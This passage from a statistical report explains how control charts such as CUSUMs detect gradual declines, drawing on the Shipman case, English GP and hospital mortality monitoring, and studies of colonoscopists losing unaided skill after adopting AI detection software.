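2. Is the reason known?
3. Is the new behaviour desirable?
4. Is it intended, and do people expect it to continue?

New limits are justified only if the answer to all four questions is yes. If the new behaviour is undesirable, Wheeler asks why the organisation is adjusting the limits instead of removing the cause of that behaviour.

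The flow chart in *Making data count* is more permissive. Under it, a team recalculates the limits if there has been a significant improvement or deterioration, the team can identify a real change in the process that caused it, and it has lasted long enough. The change doesn't have to be good, so a lasting deterioration with a known cause can become the new baseline. The trade website iSixSigma takes a middle position. It advises fixing a deterioration and keeping the old limits, but recalculating them if the damage is permanent.

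Regier's third question matters most for societal indicators. Calling a machine's wear "permanent and beyond repair" is a fairly objective judgement, but claiming that public trust will never recover is a political forecast that officials may find convenient.

Some software uses a rule to update the baseline automatically. autospc's *The Stable Shift Algorithm* notes that no approach to recalculation is universally accepted. By default, its algorithm checks whether to reset the baseline after eight readings in a row on the same side of the centre line. It calculates provisional limits from at least 21 readings, starting with the first of the eight, and rejects them if the data then shift back towards the old level. It applies the same rule to improvements and deteriorations.

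The documentation's example is a series of monthly emergency department attendances beginning in 2015. The algorithm resets the limits upward in March 2017, March 2019 and March 2021. The last reset may partly reflect recovery from the pandemic, since the previous limits came from data for March 2019 to November 2020. Someone who saw only the current limits would not know about the earlier rises, but they can be reconstructed from the algorithm's log of its decisions.

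Resetting the baseline after an alarm is still much safer than letting it roll forward silently. *Developing a system that can automatically detect health changes* describes charts of how long older adults take to move from one position to another, with a baseline from the first two weeks. After three alarm days in a row, the system can replace this baseline with one from the previous 14 days, so that it can detect a further change. The person's slower movement becomes the baseline only after the system has raised an alarm about it.

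### Compromises

An office can run one chart with a fixed baseline and another with an updated one. *Q-TRACE* (2026) takes this approach to detecting attacks on quantum communication links. Harmless drift in the equipment makes comparisons with the original reference less sensitive, so the system also compares recent data with the period just before. An attack that builds slowly enough can evade this second comparison, but the comparison with the original reference will eventually catch it.

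Running both charts can help distinguish one kind of decline from another. If only the fixed chart signals, the decline is probably slow or happened long ago. If only the updated chart signals, the indicator may have recently fallen from an unusually good level, as in the dice game. However, two charts produce more false alarms than one, and both may miss a small decline that follows a gain. The fixed chart also stays above its limit after a real decline, and people may get used to that. One remedy is to reset the sum to zero after each signal but keep the baseline. If the indicator remains one sigma low, a CUSUM with the usual settings will then signal again about every ten readings.

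The reference can also be a target, such as 38% trust. The chart then accumulates shortfalls from that figure, and a gradual decline in trust does not change the target. However, the chart would not detect a fall from 50% to 39%, and a later government can lower the target. *CGR-CUSUM* accepts the national average as a practical reference for hospitals, which works for finding a hospital that is worse than the rest. If the average is updated and all hospitals deteriorate together, none will stand out.

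An analyst can combine the two kinds of reference by using past data only from a period when performance was good enough. *Sense and sensibility*, a study of control chart rules in health care, recommends bringing a process to the desired level before calculating control limits. There may be no known way to do that for an indicator such as public trust, so the analyst might have to choose a past period that most people consider acceptable.

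Whichever baseline it uses, the office can require a written reason for every reset. The software package NHSRplotthedots gives the example of a merger between two hospital trusts, after which the analysts expected the new level to last. Its documentation, *Deviations from Excel defaults*, explains that the package breaks the chart's lines at each reset so that readers can see it. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) allows a new baseline only after the drift has stabilised and someone has audited it.

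Written reasons discourage careless resets, but a series of well-justified resets can still add up to a large loss. If trust falls by 1.5 points four times and an office resets the baseline each time with a good explanation, trust has fallen by six points in total. The record should show the total change since the first baseline next to the reason for each reset.

### Estimating the trend instead

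Sometimes an analyst doesn't need a chart and can fit a line to the whole record and report its slope with a margin of error. For *n* independent yearly readings, the standard error of the slope is about sigma × √(12/*n*³), so it shrinks quickly as the record gets longer.

With 20 yearly trust surveys, the standard error of the fitted slope is about 0.06 points a year. If the fitted line falls by 0.2 points a year, the 95% confidence interval for the decline is roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points a year, which is good evidence that trust is falling. A chart with a five-year rolling baseline would miss this decline for 50 years.

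The main difficulty is that the margin of error depends on how the indicator varies around its trend. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.5, the interval widens to between about zero and 0.4 points a year, and the evidence becomes borderline. Cohn and Lins (2005) argue in *Naturally Trendy* that the significance of a trend depends on subjective assumptions about the underlying process. In the climate-related records they consider, natural swings may persist for a very long time, so an apparent trend over 30 years could be part of such a swing, and the data alone may not be enough to tell.

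Weak trends also take a long time to establish. With independent readings, a decline of 0.1 sigma a year takes about 23 years to have a 90% chance of giving a significant result at the 5% level, and a decline half as fast takes about 37. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, found that the time needed to detect a trend in environmental data depends strongly on the size and autocorrelation of the noise. In very noisy data, the time needed can be impractically long. Parker simulated a gradual 20% rise in the sediment that rivers carry and found that a standard trend test would take well over 100 years to detect it at most measuring stations.

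The choice of period matters too. The Climate Data Guide's *Trend Analysis* notes that the global temperature record since 1850 shows undeniable warming but includes 10- to 15-year stretches of falling temperatures. Someone who chose one of those stretches after seeing the data could report a decline. Changes in instruments can also create a false trend or set off a false alarm on a chart.

Estimating the trend works better when a long record already exists, when the decline may have started before monitoring did, or when people mainly want to know how much has been lost. A chart is better for deciding each year whether to act, because its limits account for repeated checks. If someone refits the trend line every year and acts the first time the result is significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm at some point is well above 5%. An office could run a chart with a fixed baseline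 every year and estimate the long-run trend every five or ten years, on dates set in advance.

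## What happened when health services used the charts?

Health services have run control charts on deaths and illness for more than twenty years, and their experience is the closest real test of the charts as triggers for public action. The best-known case is Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed patients between 1975 and 1998. A jury convicted him of 15 murders, but a public inquiry identified 215 confirmed victims and 45 probable ones (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004, *Shipman's statistical legacy*).

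### Could a chart have caught Shipman?

In 2001 Richard Baker, a professor who reviewed Shipman's practice for the government, counted the death certificates Shipman had signed for people who died at home or in his surgery. He compared the total with the number expected based on other local doctors. By 1998 the excess among people aged 65 or over was 175 women and 49 men, almost exactly the number of victims of that age whom the inquiry later confirmed.

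David Spiegelhalter and colleagues calculated that a CUSUM comparing deaths among Shipman's patients with the expected number would have signalled at the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest. His 65th victim died in January 1986, so the signal would have come after about 64 victims had died, but before nearly 200 others. Spiegelhalter and Best stress that this was possible only in theory, because nobody had data on death rates among individual doctors' patients. According to a summary by the Health Foundation, a health charity, the inquiry reported in 2004 that the local bodies responsible for family doctors had lacked any monitoring that might have exposed him.

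Paul Aylin and three colleagues at Imperial College London tested a more realistic system for the inquiry and published the results in *Following Shipman* (2003). They used yearly deaths among the patients of 1,009 family doctors in five English health authorities from 1993 to 1999. Death rates varied more than thirtyfold between doctors, even after the team adjusted for patients' ages, and the data contained very little about how ill the patients were. The team therefore used a larger sigma to allow for differences between doctors that they couldn't measure.

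A larger sigma makes a chart less likely to flag innocent doctors, but it also makes a killer harder to detect. *Could maths have caught Shipman?* (Thomas, 2003) reports that Shipman had about ten excess deaths a year in the early 1990s, or 1.7 sigma, and nearly 40 in 1998, or 6.6 sigma. One sigma was therefore about six deaths a year. A doctor who killed three patients a year would have raised the indicator by only half a sigma, and a CUSUM with the usual settings would take an average of 38 years to detect that from yearly data.

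When Aylin's team designed the chart to detect a rise of two sigma, 33 of the 1,009 doctors crossed the limit. Shipman was one of them but not the most extreme, although he murdered at least 142 people in the period. When they designed it to detect a rise of four sigma, 12 doctors did, including Shipman.

The four-sigma chart would have signalled about 18 months before anyone raised concerns about Shipman, according to evidence given to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later inquiry into the deaths of babies at an English hospital. That is much less than 13 years, partly because the data began only in 1993 and partly because of the chart's design. A chart designed to detect a four-sigma rise has an allowance of two sigma, so while Shipman's excess was around 1.7 sigma, the chart's sum would have tended to fall back to zero. It could grow steadily only after he began killing more people.

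England and Wales had at least 27,000 family doctors at the time. If the same proportions had crossed the limits nationally, the two-sigma chart would have flagged about 880 doctors over seven years, and the four-sigma chart about 320. Aylin's team set stricter limits because they were screening many doctors at once, but such limits mainly reduce false alarms caused by chance. If a doctor's patients are frailer than average, their death rate is higher every year, and a CUSUM adds up the extra deaths in the same way as it would if the doctor were murdering patients.

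### Why the other doctors crossed the limit

The inquiry asked local health bodies to investigate the 11 other doctors whom the four-sigma chart had flagged. Five of them worked in West Sussex. *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) confirmed that their patients' death rates were unusual, at 45% to 139% above the county average for patients of the same age and sex. In the year when each doctor's chart signalled, there were 16 to 29 extra deaths per doctor, more than Shipman's total of about ten a year in the early 1990s.

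The most likely explanation was that these doctors looked after many nursing-home residents. More than a third of their patients' deaths were in nursing homes, compared with 22% across West Sussex, and the doctors with the largest share of such deaths also had the highest death rates. Two experienced local doctors read the records of 153 dead patients and found no evidence of poor care. In 114 cases, at least one of them would have signed the death certificate. In the other 39, both were unsure, mostly because the records contained too little information. Only one of those 39 records adequately described the patient's last illness or most recent care.

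This evidence doesn't completely clear the doctors, because a missing record doesn't prove that a death was natural. Billett and colleagues couldn't calculate a death rate for nursing-home residents because the patient register didn't record how many each doctor had. They acknowledge that care in nursing homes can be poor, so attributing the deaths to a "nursing-home effect" could hide a real problem. Still, they report that investigations of other flagged doctors led to the same explanation, and nobody found another doctor who was murdering patients as Shipman had.

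*A practical method for monitoring general practice mortality in the UK* (Mohammed, Booth and colleagues, 2005) describes a pilot in Northern Ireland that had similar results. The researchers linked death records from 1994 to 2001 for 114 practices and plotted them on Shewhart charts. Some charts compared the practices with one another, and others followed each practice over 28 quarters. After adjustment for age, sex and deprivation, the comparison between practices put 18 outside the limits, 11 with high mortality and 7 with low.

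Investigators found an explanation for the high mortality at all 11 practices. Six had large numbers of nursing-home patients, and five served very deprived or unusually ill populations that the adjustment had not fully captured. For three of the seven low-mortality practices, the adjustment had made patients look poorer and sicker than they were. The practices received their own charts and came to workshops, where they broadly supported monitoring but worried that the figures would be published.

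The pilot showed that doctors will cooperate with such a system, but it couldn't test whether the system would catch a murderer, because the data included no known murderers. Doctors could also easily avoid scrutiny, because investigation was voluntary and the main comparison excluded practices that had merged or split, which were more than a fifth of the total.

### Detecting a murderer within three years

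Since 2004, British patients have registered with a practice instead of an individual doctor. This makes a doctor who murders patients harder to detect, because those deaths are counted together with deaths among the other doctors' patients. The Imperial team estimated that seven years of CUSUM monitoring would have an 82–97% chance of detecting a doctor who killed ten patients a year if it tracked individual doctors, but only a 41–75% chance if it tracked practices.

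A doctor who was murdering patients and knew about the charts could also move to another practice before the evidence built up. Only 60% of Scottish practices kept the same senior doctors over three years, so researchers in Scotland took three years as the longest period over which monitoring could reliably gather evidence about one doctor. They simulated 405,000 patients in 75 practices, added five or ten deaths a year to one practice, and recorded how often each chart flagged it. They also applied the charts to real records from 998 Scottish practices to see how many would need investigation.

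The table gives results for deaths at home, where Shipman usually killed. Each range runs from a practice with fairly low underlying mortality to one with fairly high mortality.

| Chart | Detection, 10 extra deaths a year | Detection, 5 extra deaths a year | Real practices flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, *k* = 1, *h* = 3 | 95–100% | 44–96% | 28% |
| CUSUM, *k* = 2, *h* = 5 | 85–99% | 25–88% | 15% |
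| Shewhart, 95% limits | 82–100% | 8–93% | 3% |
| Shewhart, 99.9% limits | 23–98% | 0–55% | 0.2% |
| EWMA, *L* = 3 | 54–58% | 22–46% | 21% |

When a murderer caused ten extra deaths a year, both CUSUMs detected the murderer well over half the time in either kind of practice. With five extra deaths, they missed most murderers in low-mortality practices. When the researchers counted all deaths instead of only deaths at home, the CUSUMs detected even ten extra a year only about half the time in a low-mortality practice. The CUSUMs also flagged between 15% and 28% of the real practices, and it is safe to assume that almost none of those had a murderer.

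The Shewhart chart with 95% limits detected ten deaths a year nearly as well as the second CUSUM and flagged a fifth as many practices. With only three yearly readings to add up, the CUSUM couldn't show the advantage it has in long series. The comparison is rough, though, because the researchers didn't set the charts to the same false alarm rate. The EWMA's weak result is not good evidence against EWMAs in general, since this version used only two years of data and gave the older year a weight of just 0.2.

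A doctor who kills ten patients a year will have killed thirty after three years. The researchers concluded that such monitoring could at best be a backstop if everything else failed, and that examining each death more closely would do more good.

### Adjusting for each patient's risk

Hospitals know much more about their patients than the family doctors' register recorded, so a hospital chart can allow for how ill each patient was. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, explain how a risk-adjusted CUSUM does this. A statistical model first estimates each patient's probability of death, *p*, from characteristics such as age and sex. The chart then tests whether the odds of death are *R* times what the model predicts, and *R* = 2 is a common choice. Each patient changes the sum by one of two amounts:

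- if the patient dies, log[*R*/(1 − *p* + *Rp*)]
- if the patient survives, log[1/(1 − *p* + *Rp*)]

With *R* = 2, the death of a patient with a 1% risk adds 0.68, while the death of a patient with a 50% risk adds only 0.29. Survival subtracts 0.01 for the first patient and 0.41 for the second. A surgeon who takes on dangerous operations can therefore lose many patients without causing a signal, as long as the number is about what the model predicts.

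For a surgeon whose patients all have a 5% risk of death, Steiner and Woodall set the limit at 2.9, which gives a false alarm about every 1,300 patients. Each death adds 0.64 to the score and each survival subtracts 0.05, so five deaths in a row would cause a signal whatever the score was beforehand.

A popular alternative to the CUSUM is a plain running total of expected minus actual deaths. This total never resets, so good early results can hide a later deterioration. In simulations of a surgeon with six deaths in a row shortly before the 100th patient, the CUSUM was always above its limit at that patient, while the running total was outside its limits only 32% of the time.

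### England's hospital mortality alerts

Since 2007, a unit at Imperial College has run risk-adjusted CUSUMs every month for English hospitals. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) describes the charts, which cover 122 diagnoses and procedures at about 135 hospital trusts (each runs one or more hospitals). The risk model adjusts for the patient's age, sex, diagnosis, other illnesses, neighbourhood deprivation and previous emergency admissions, as well as the season and whether the admission was an emergency.

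About three months after a chart crosses its limit, the unit writes to the hospital. It also informs the Care Quality Commission, the national regulator, which usually asks for a review of patients' notes and evidence of improvements. The commission's inquiries typically finish about nine months after the chart crossed the limit.

Cecil and colleagues report that the system's alerts were critical in triggering the first investigation of Stafford Hospital, which revealed severe failings in emergency care. They run the system themselves, but a companion article, *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, reports that the public inquiry that followed did recommend that every hospital trust have real-time information on mortality. The screening of family doctors did not lead to an investigation that found a serious problem.

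The designers worried that frequent false alarms would erode confidence, so they set each chart's limit to give a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year. But with 122 charts for each of 135 trusts, or 16,470 in total, the system should still produce about 16 false alarms a year, or 49 over three years. It generated 255 alerts between January 2011 and November 2013, so chance could account for about 19% of them.

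That estimate covers only random variation. Coding errors and illnesses that the risk model misses can also cause alerts. Nobody knows what share of the other 81% reflected poor care.

### Did the alerts save lives?

Cecil and colleagues studied 172 alerts, covering the year before each one and almost two years afterwards. They measured relative risk, which is the number of deaths divided by the number expected under the model. It rose by about 5% a month in the year before an alert. They estimated from their model that it fell by 61% over the next nine months, and it returned to the expected level within 18 months.

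The fall appears smaller in the same study's raw averages. In the three months up to an alert, a typical group of patients had 3.8 deaths a month, compared with the 2.0 the model predicted, a ratio of 1.9. Ten to twelve months after the alert, the ratio was 1.14, or 40% lower. The 61% figure appears to compare mortality with the level it would have reached if it had kept rising by 5% a month, and there is no way to know whether it would have.

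Much of the fall also came too early for the letters to have caused it. In the first three months after an alert, the ratio dropped to 1.3, so about two-thirds of the excess had gone. Most hospitals would have received the letter only at the end of that period or later. Cecil and colleagues suggest that some hospitals may have watched their own figures and acted before they heard from the unit.

Another possible reason is regression to the mean. A chart signals after an unusually bad run, which is often partly bad luck. Bad luck doesn't usually continue, so deaths tend to fall afterwards even if the hospital does nothing. Looking only at runs that triggered an alert also makes the rise beforehand look steeper than it was. This is why Cecil and colleagues did not claim that the alerts caused the fall.

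A fair test would need hospitals with equally bad figures that received no letter. The unit withheld 52 of the 255 alerts because they involved few deaths or repeated an earlier alert, so those hospitals are not a good comparison. Withholding letters at random would solve the problem, but it would be hard to justify when patients might be dying from poor care.

### Improvement without any intervention

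A study of newborn babies shows how regression to the mean can look like a real change. In *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, Sibanda and Sibanda (2007) used CUSUMs to track births at Southmead Hospital in Bristol. They counted babies with a low Apgar score, a rating of a newborn's condition, five minutes after birth. The hospital had roughly halved its rate of low scores after it began training staff for emergencies in 2000. The charts covered 2005, and their baseline was the rate over the four years after training began, 0.44% of about 15,000 births.

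A risk model explained almost none of the variation, so Sibanda and Sibanda ran separate charts for first-time mothers and for women who had given birth before. Both charts signalled twice. Among women who had given birth before, each signal came after only four low scores, the first in 393 births and the next in 418. Only three babies in that group's remaining 1,251 births had low scores, a rate of 0.24%, compared with a baseline of 0.29%. The rate among first-time mothers also fell below its baseline after the second signal.

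Sibanda and Sibanda analysed the data after the year was over, so nobody had acted on the signals. If the hospital had retrained its staff after the second signal, the figures would have made it look as if the retraining had worked.

It isn't certain that anything had gone wrong. Sibanda and Sibanda chose low limits so that the charts would quickly detect a return to the old rates. Going by their run lengths, the charts for a rise would together produce between one and two false alarms in a year with that many births. They produced four signals. The hospital had 27 low scores in 2005, when the baseline predicted about 18. Chance alone would produce that many about one year in 40, which suggests a real rise but doesn't prove one.

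### An outbreak that started before the baseline

In 2003, health officials in New South Wales set up a surveillance system for the Rugby World Cup. *An automated, broad-based, near real-time public health surveillance system* (Muscatello, Churches and colleagues, 2005) describes how the system sorted visits to 12 hospital emergency departments into 30 categories, such as asthma or head injury. A modified CUSUM compared each day's count with the count on the same day of the previous week.

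In the last 25 days of the tournament, the CUSUM gave 21 signals. An epidemiologist investigated them and decided none needed further action. The system missed two real outbreaks, one of diarrhoea in children and one of whooping cough. Both were under way before the tournament, and the system's records went back only to 1 September, less than six weeks before the first match. The counts were already high when monitoring began, so the outbreaks didn't stand out.

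Muscatello and colleagues learned only later, from an older database of emergency visits, that the diarrhoea outbreak was unusually large. The Sydney baseline had about forty daily readings by the first match, and a yearly survey would take about forty years to collect as many.

### Investigating an alarm

Sibanda and Sibanda advise checking the data before anything else. The Northern Ireland investigators did so, then looked in a fixed order at the mix of patients, how the practice was organised and delivered care, and finally individual staff. This order puts common and harmless explanations first and spares innocent people an accusation. But it has a serious flaw if the aim is to find a murderer, because a plausible early explanation, such as having patients in nursing homes, could end the investigation before anyone looks at the individual doctor.

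The two aims also call for different kinds of investigation. Doctors are more likely to help improve care if the process is open, while a murder inquiry has to stay secret so that the suspect can't destroy evidence. A monitoring office would have to decide which kind to hold before it knew what had caused the signal.

Investigations are also expensive. The West Sussex study cost several thousand pounds for five doctors, and checking the roughly 320 doctors whom a national four-sigma chart might have flagged would take 64 such studies. If the patient register had recorded who lived in a nursing home, the charts could have allowed for it, which might have avoided many of the alarms and the work of investigating them.

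Better adjustment would also give practices less incentive to game the figures. A practice can lower its death rate, and so improve its chart, by refusing nursing-home residents, which would leave vulnerable people without a doctor.

Another way to avoid false alarms is to choose a better indicator. The evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry recommends monitoring a few outcomes that are likely to result from poor care and unlikely to result from known medical conditions. Deaths among a family doctor's patients don't meet the second criterion, since most patients who die are old or ill. But outcomes that meet both criteria tend to be rare, which slows detection. When Steiner and Woodall simulated a surgeon whose death rate had doubled from 1% to 2%, the CUSUM was above its limit at the 200th patient only 32% of the time. Combining data from several surgeons or hospitals would provide more cases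 but make one bad performer harder to detect among the good ones, as happened when monitoring moved from doctors to practices.

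## Can the charts detect a loss of professional skill?

Professional skill is easiest to chart when every task leaves a recorded result, as a colonoscopy does. Doctors examine the bowel with a camera and remove any adenomas they find, which are growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

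AI software can now mark likely growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and doctors who rely on it might get worse at finding adenomas unaided. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that 77% of physicians in a US survey worry about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a loss at four Polish centres. After the software arrived, the centres switched it on or off according to the date, so the same 19 doctors still did many procedures without it. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) in the three months before the software arrived, and in 145 of 648 unaided procedures (22.4%) in the three months after, a fall of about 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

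### How strong is the evidence?

This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but the reason for referral was unknown for more than a third of patients. With more procedures to do, doctors may also have spent less time on each, but the study had no data on inspection time.

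Two other studies found no lasting loss. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori et al., 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. It measured the share of procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a slightly different indicator. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped.

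Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days during the period when their unaided work was measured. The Japanese doctors also worked both with and without AI throughout, so this doesn't explain the Japanese result. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out that the Japanese team included developers of the AI system, but this is no reason to dismiss results from 2,356 unaided procedures.

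The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than they seem to, because a real loss of two to five points would fit both. The Norwegian margin of error includes falls of up to about five points among experienced doctors, and the Polish one includes falls as small as 1.6 points. A six-point fall is still useful to design a chart for, but nobody has established that AI causes a loss that large.

### A chart for the detection rate

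The yes/no CUSUM described earlier needs two rates, here 28.4% for normal and 22.4% for the change. A detection is now good news, so it lowers the sum:

- after a procedure that finds an adenoma, log(0.224/0.284) = −0.237
- after a procedure that finds none, log(0.776/0.716) = +0.080

About three procedures without a detection offset one with a detection, so the sum stays level on average when the detection rate is 25.3%. On average, it falls by about 0.0098 per procedure at the normal rate and rises by about 0.0093 at the lower rate. These changes are small because most procedures detect nothing, whether or not the doctor's skill has declined.

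Suppose we accept one false alarm per 10,000 procedures. Adapted to these weights, Siegmund's approximation gives

procedures between false alarms ≈ (e^*b* − *b* − 1)/0.0098

delay ≈ (*b* − 1 + e^(−*b*))/0.0093

where *b* is the decision limit plus a small correction for overshoot. The first equation gives *b* ≈ 4.64, so the limit itself is about 4.5. The second then gives a delay of about 400 procedures.

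Lorden's cruder rule divides log(10,000), or 9.21, by the information per procedure, 0.0093, and gives about 990 procedures. This figure is so much higher because it is based on a limit of 9.21, at which false alarms would be about a million procedures apart.

The delay also depends on the size of the real fall. If the rate fell by only 1.6 points, the lower end of the Polish confidence interval, the same chart would take about 2,600 procedures to signal. A fall of 10.5 points would take about 180. Detection therefore depends heavily on the number of procedures, although the editorial on the Japanese study describes CUSUM analysis as "independent of sample size". If a chart hasn't signalled after 200 procedures, a six-point fall may still have occurred.

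### One doctor, a hospital or a region

In the three months after AI arrived, each Polish doctor averaged about 11 unaided procedures a month. At that pace, the chart would perform as follows after a six-point fall:

| Unit | Unaided procedures a month | Average delay | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor | 11 | 3 years | 73 years |
| One centre | 54 | 7 months | 15 years |
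| Four centres | 216 | 8 weeks | 4 years |
| Region with 40 such centres | 2,160 | 6 days | 5 months |

The region would want fewer false alarms, and it could raise the limit to get them without delaying detection much. If false alarms were a million procedures apart, or about 39 years, detection would still take only about 12 days. This assumes that every doctor's skill falls at once. If only one doctor in 19 gets worse by six points, the group's average falls by just 0.3 points.

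A six-point fall means that in about 24 of every 400 patients, the doctor finds no adenoma but would once have found one. If 19 doctors declined this much at the same time and each had a separate chart, there would be about 450 such patients by the time the average chart signalled. A single chart combining all their work would signal after about 24 such patients.

Individual charts also need a baseline for each doctor. In the Norwegian study, the six experienced doctors started with rates between 11.6% and 37.3%, so a common baseline would flag some immediately and miss large declines in others. But the Polish doctors averaged only 42 procedures each before AI was introduced. With that many procedures, a rate of 28% has a standard error of seven percentage points, which is larger than the fall the chart is meant to detect. Reducing the error to two points would take about 500 procedures per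 doctor, or three years' work at that pace.

The standard error for all four centres together is 1.6 points. If the baseline were too high by that much, false alarms would come every 2,600 procedures instead of every 10,000.

Skill could also decline gradually. If the rate at one centre fell by one point a year, the chart would signal after three or four years, by a rough calculation. The centre adds about 650 results a year, so its chart would signal much sooner than a chart of an annual trust survey would for a decline of similar relative size.

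### Measuring skill without the AI's help

A hospital that charts all its procedures together may see no problem. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If unaided skill fell to 22.4% and AI added 8.1 points, the assisted rate would be 30.5%, higher than before the hospital bought the software. The loss of skill would show only when the software failed or missed something.

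The assisted rate at the Polish centres was 25.3%, below the original 28.4%. The CUSUM happens to have no upward or downward trend at 25.3%, so a chart of assisted procedures would have signalled only through chance variation, after about 1,100 procedures on average.

The extra adenomas detected with AI may not be the important ones. In *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, which covers 17,604 procedures, the detection rate was 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without. The gain was mainly in very small adenomas, while the rate for advanced ones was about 5.6% with AI and 5.7% without.

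In a letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East argue that AI might distract doctors from serious growths. Doctors in that study found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. Okumura and colleagues answer in *Reply to Henry and East* that these numbers are small and that detecting cancers averaging 2 cm is unlikely to depend on AI. They think unmeasured differences between the patients are a more likely explanation. Their answer is plausible, but a hospital should still chart advanced growths separately, because a rising overall detection rate could hide a fall in the detections that matter most.

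The hospital therefore has to keep doing some procedures without AI. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, recommend auditing performance with and without AI as separate indicators and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* compares this practice to that of pilots, who must regularly fly without autopilot, and argues that institutions should require it rather than leave it to individuals.

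The chart detects a decline faster when a hospital does more procedures without AI. The Polish centres did nearly half their procedures unaided because they were part of a trial. A centre with the same total workload that did only one in ten unaided would have about 12 a month, and would need nearly three years to detect a six-point fall. Working unaided may also mean missing adenomas that doctors would have found with AI. If AI really adds 8.1 points, doctors would miss them in about 32 patients over 400 unaided procedures. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors say that many observational studies have found no such benefit, so the number could be much lower. They also call their study hypothesis-generating.

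Someone other than the doctor should choose which procedures are done without the AI, by date or at random, because a doctor might switch it off for easy patients. Even then, doctors know when the AI is off and may concentrate harder under observation, so the chart could overstate how well they would perform if the software failed on an ordinary day.

Patients also have to be comparable over time. In the Polish data, doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. In Norway, the rate was 56% for patients having check-ups after earlier polyps or cancer, compared with 30% for those with symptoms. If check-ups replaced a tenth of a clinic's procedures for symptoms, its rate would rise by nearly three points, enough to hide nearly half of a six-point loss. Risk adjustment, as in the hospital charts, can correct for this if someone records why each patient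 came.

A test with known answers would need fewer cases. If 40% of patients have an adenoma, a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4% means that doctors go from finding 71% of the patients who have one to finding 56%. A CUSUM would need about 100 cases instead of 400 to detect that loss if doctors examined recordings from patients known to have adenomas. Every doctor would also see the same recordings, though watching a recording doesn't test how well a doctor moves the camera.

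Doctors who trained with AI have no earlier unaided record to serve as a baseline, so a chart would have to use a target or the results of other doctors instead. Training with AI may not have made them less skilled. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better results in later colonoscopies for trainees who had learned with AI, but it covered only six doctors.

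### Charts of individual surgeons

Surgeons already use CUSUMs to follow their own results. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, drew them for 45 surgeons in Lyon, using 10,974 operations over 14 months. They tracked major adverse events during surgery or in the next 30 days, which occurred in 19.2% of operations. To make the charts easier to read, they plotted the running difference between actual and expected events and used a CUSUM to colour the stretches where results had clearly got worse or better.

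The charts were designed to detect a doubling or halving of the adverse event rate. A rise from 19.2% to 38.4% provides about ten times as much information per case as the fall in the Polish study. A CUSUM set to give one false alarm per 10,000 operations would detect that rise after roughly 60 operations, or three or four months' work for the average surgeon in Lyon.

Smaller changes are much harder to detect in one surgeon's results. Steiner and Woodall simulated a surgeon whose death rate rose from 10% to 12.5% after the first 100 patients. A hundred patients later, the CUSUM was above its limit in only 12% of simulations, and designing it for that exact change raised the figure to 15%. The Polish fall, about a fifth of the original rate, was similar in relative size. Individual charts therefore work well for finding a surgeon who has suddenly got much worse, but a small loss shared by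 a whole profession will show up sooner in combined data.

CUSUMs are also used in training. Okumura and colleagues cite studies that used them to plot learning curves for hip arthroscopy and for ultrasound examination of the airways. A hospital that keeps such a chart for trainees could continue it after they qualify, to build a long baseline of their unaided performance before it introduces any new software.

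### Why national skills tests are a poor fit

PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, has usually taken place every three years since 2000. The first two cycles of PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills, were about a decade apart. Both measure what people can do without AI, and both reuse questions so that results are comparable over time. But they measure general abilities such as reading and mathematics, and they are too infrequent for a control chart.

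A baseline of 20 PISA readings would take about 60 years to collect. Even if one false alarm every 20 readings is acceptable, a CUSUM needs 3.4 readings to detect a one-sigma step, which would take about ten years for PISA and more than thirty for PIAAC. Each round tests thousands of people in most countries, so it makes more sense to compare two rounds directly and report the difference with its margin of error.

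Testing fewer people more often would suit a chart better. A country that tests 6,000 pupils every three years could test about 170 a month instead. PISA scores have a standard deviation of roughly 100 points, so a monthly average would have a sigma of about 8 points if the pupils were a simple random sample. A CUSUM with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 would then detect a lasting 10-point fall after about seven months. In practice it would take longer because pupils at the same school tend to have similar scores. The analyst would also have to allow for the time of year.

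## Can the charts detect a decline in public trust?

Trust surveys, like national skills tests, produce few readings. Trust also responds to the news, so its true level moves from year to year even without a long-term decline. The trust example does not yet include this movement, because its sigma of 1.5 points assumes a simple random sample of 1,000 people and an underlying level of exactly 40%.

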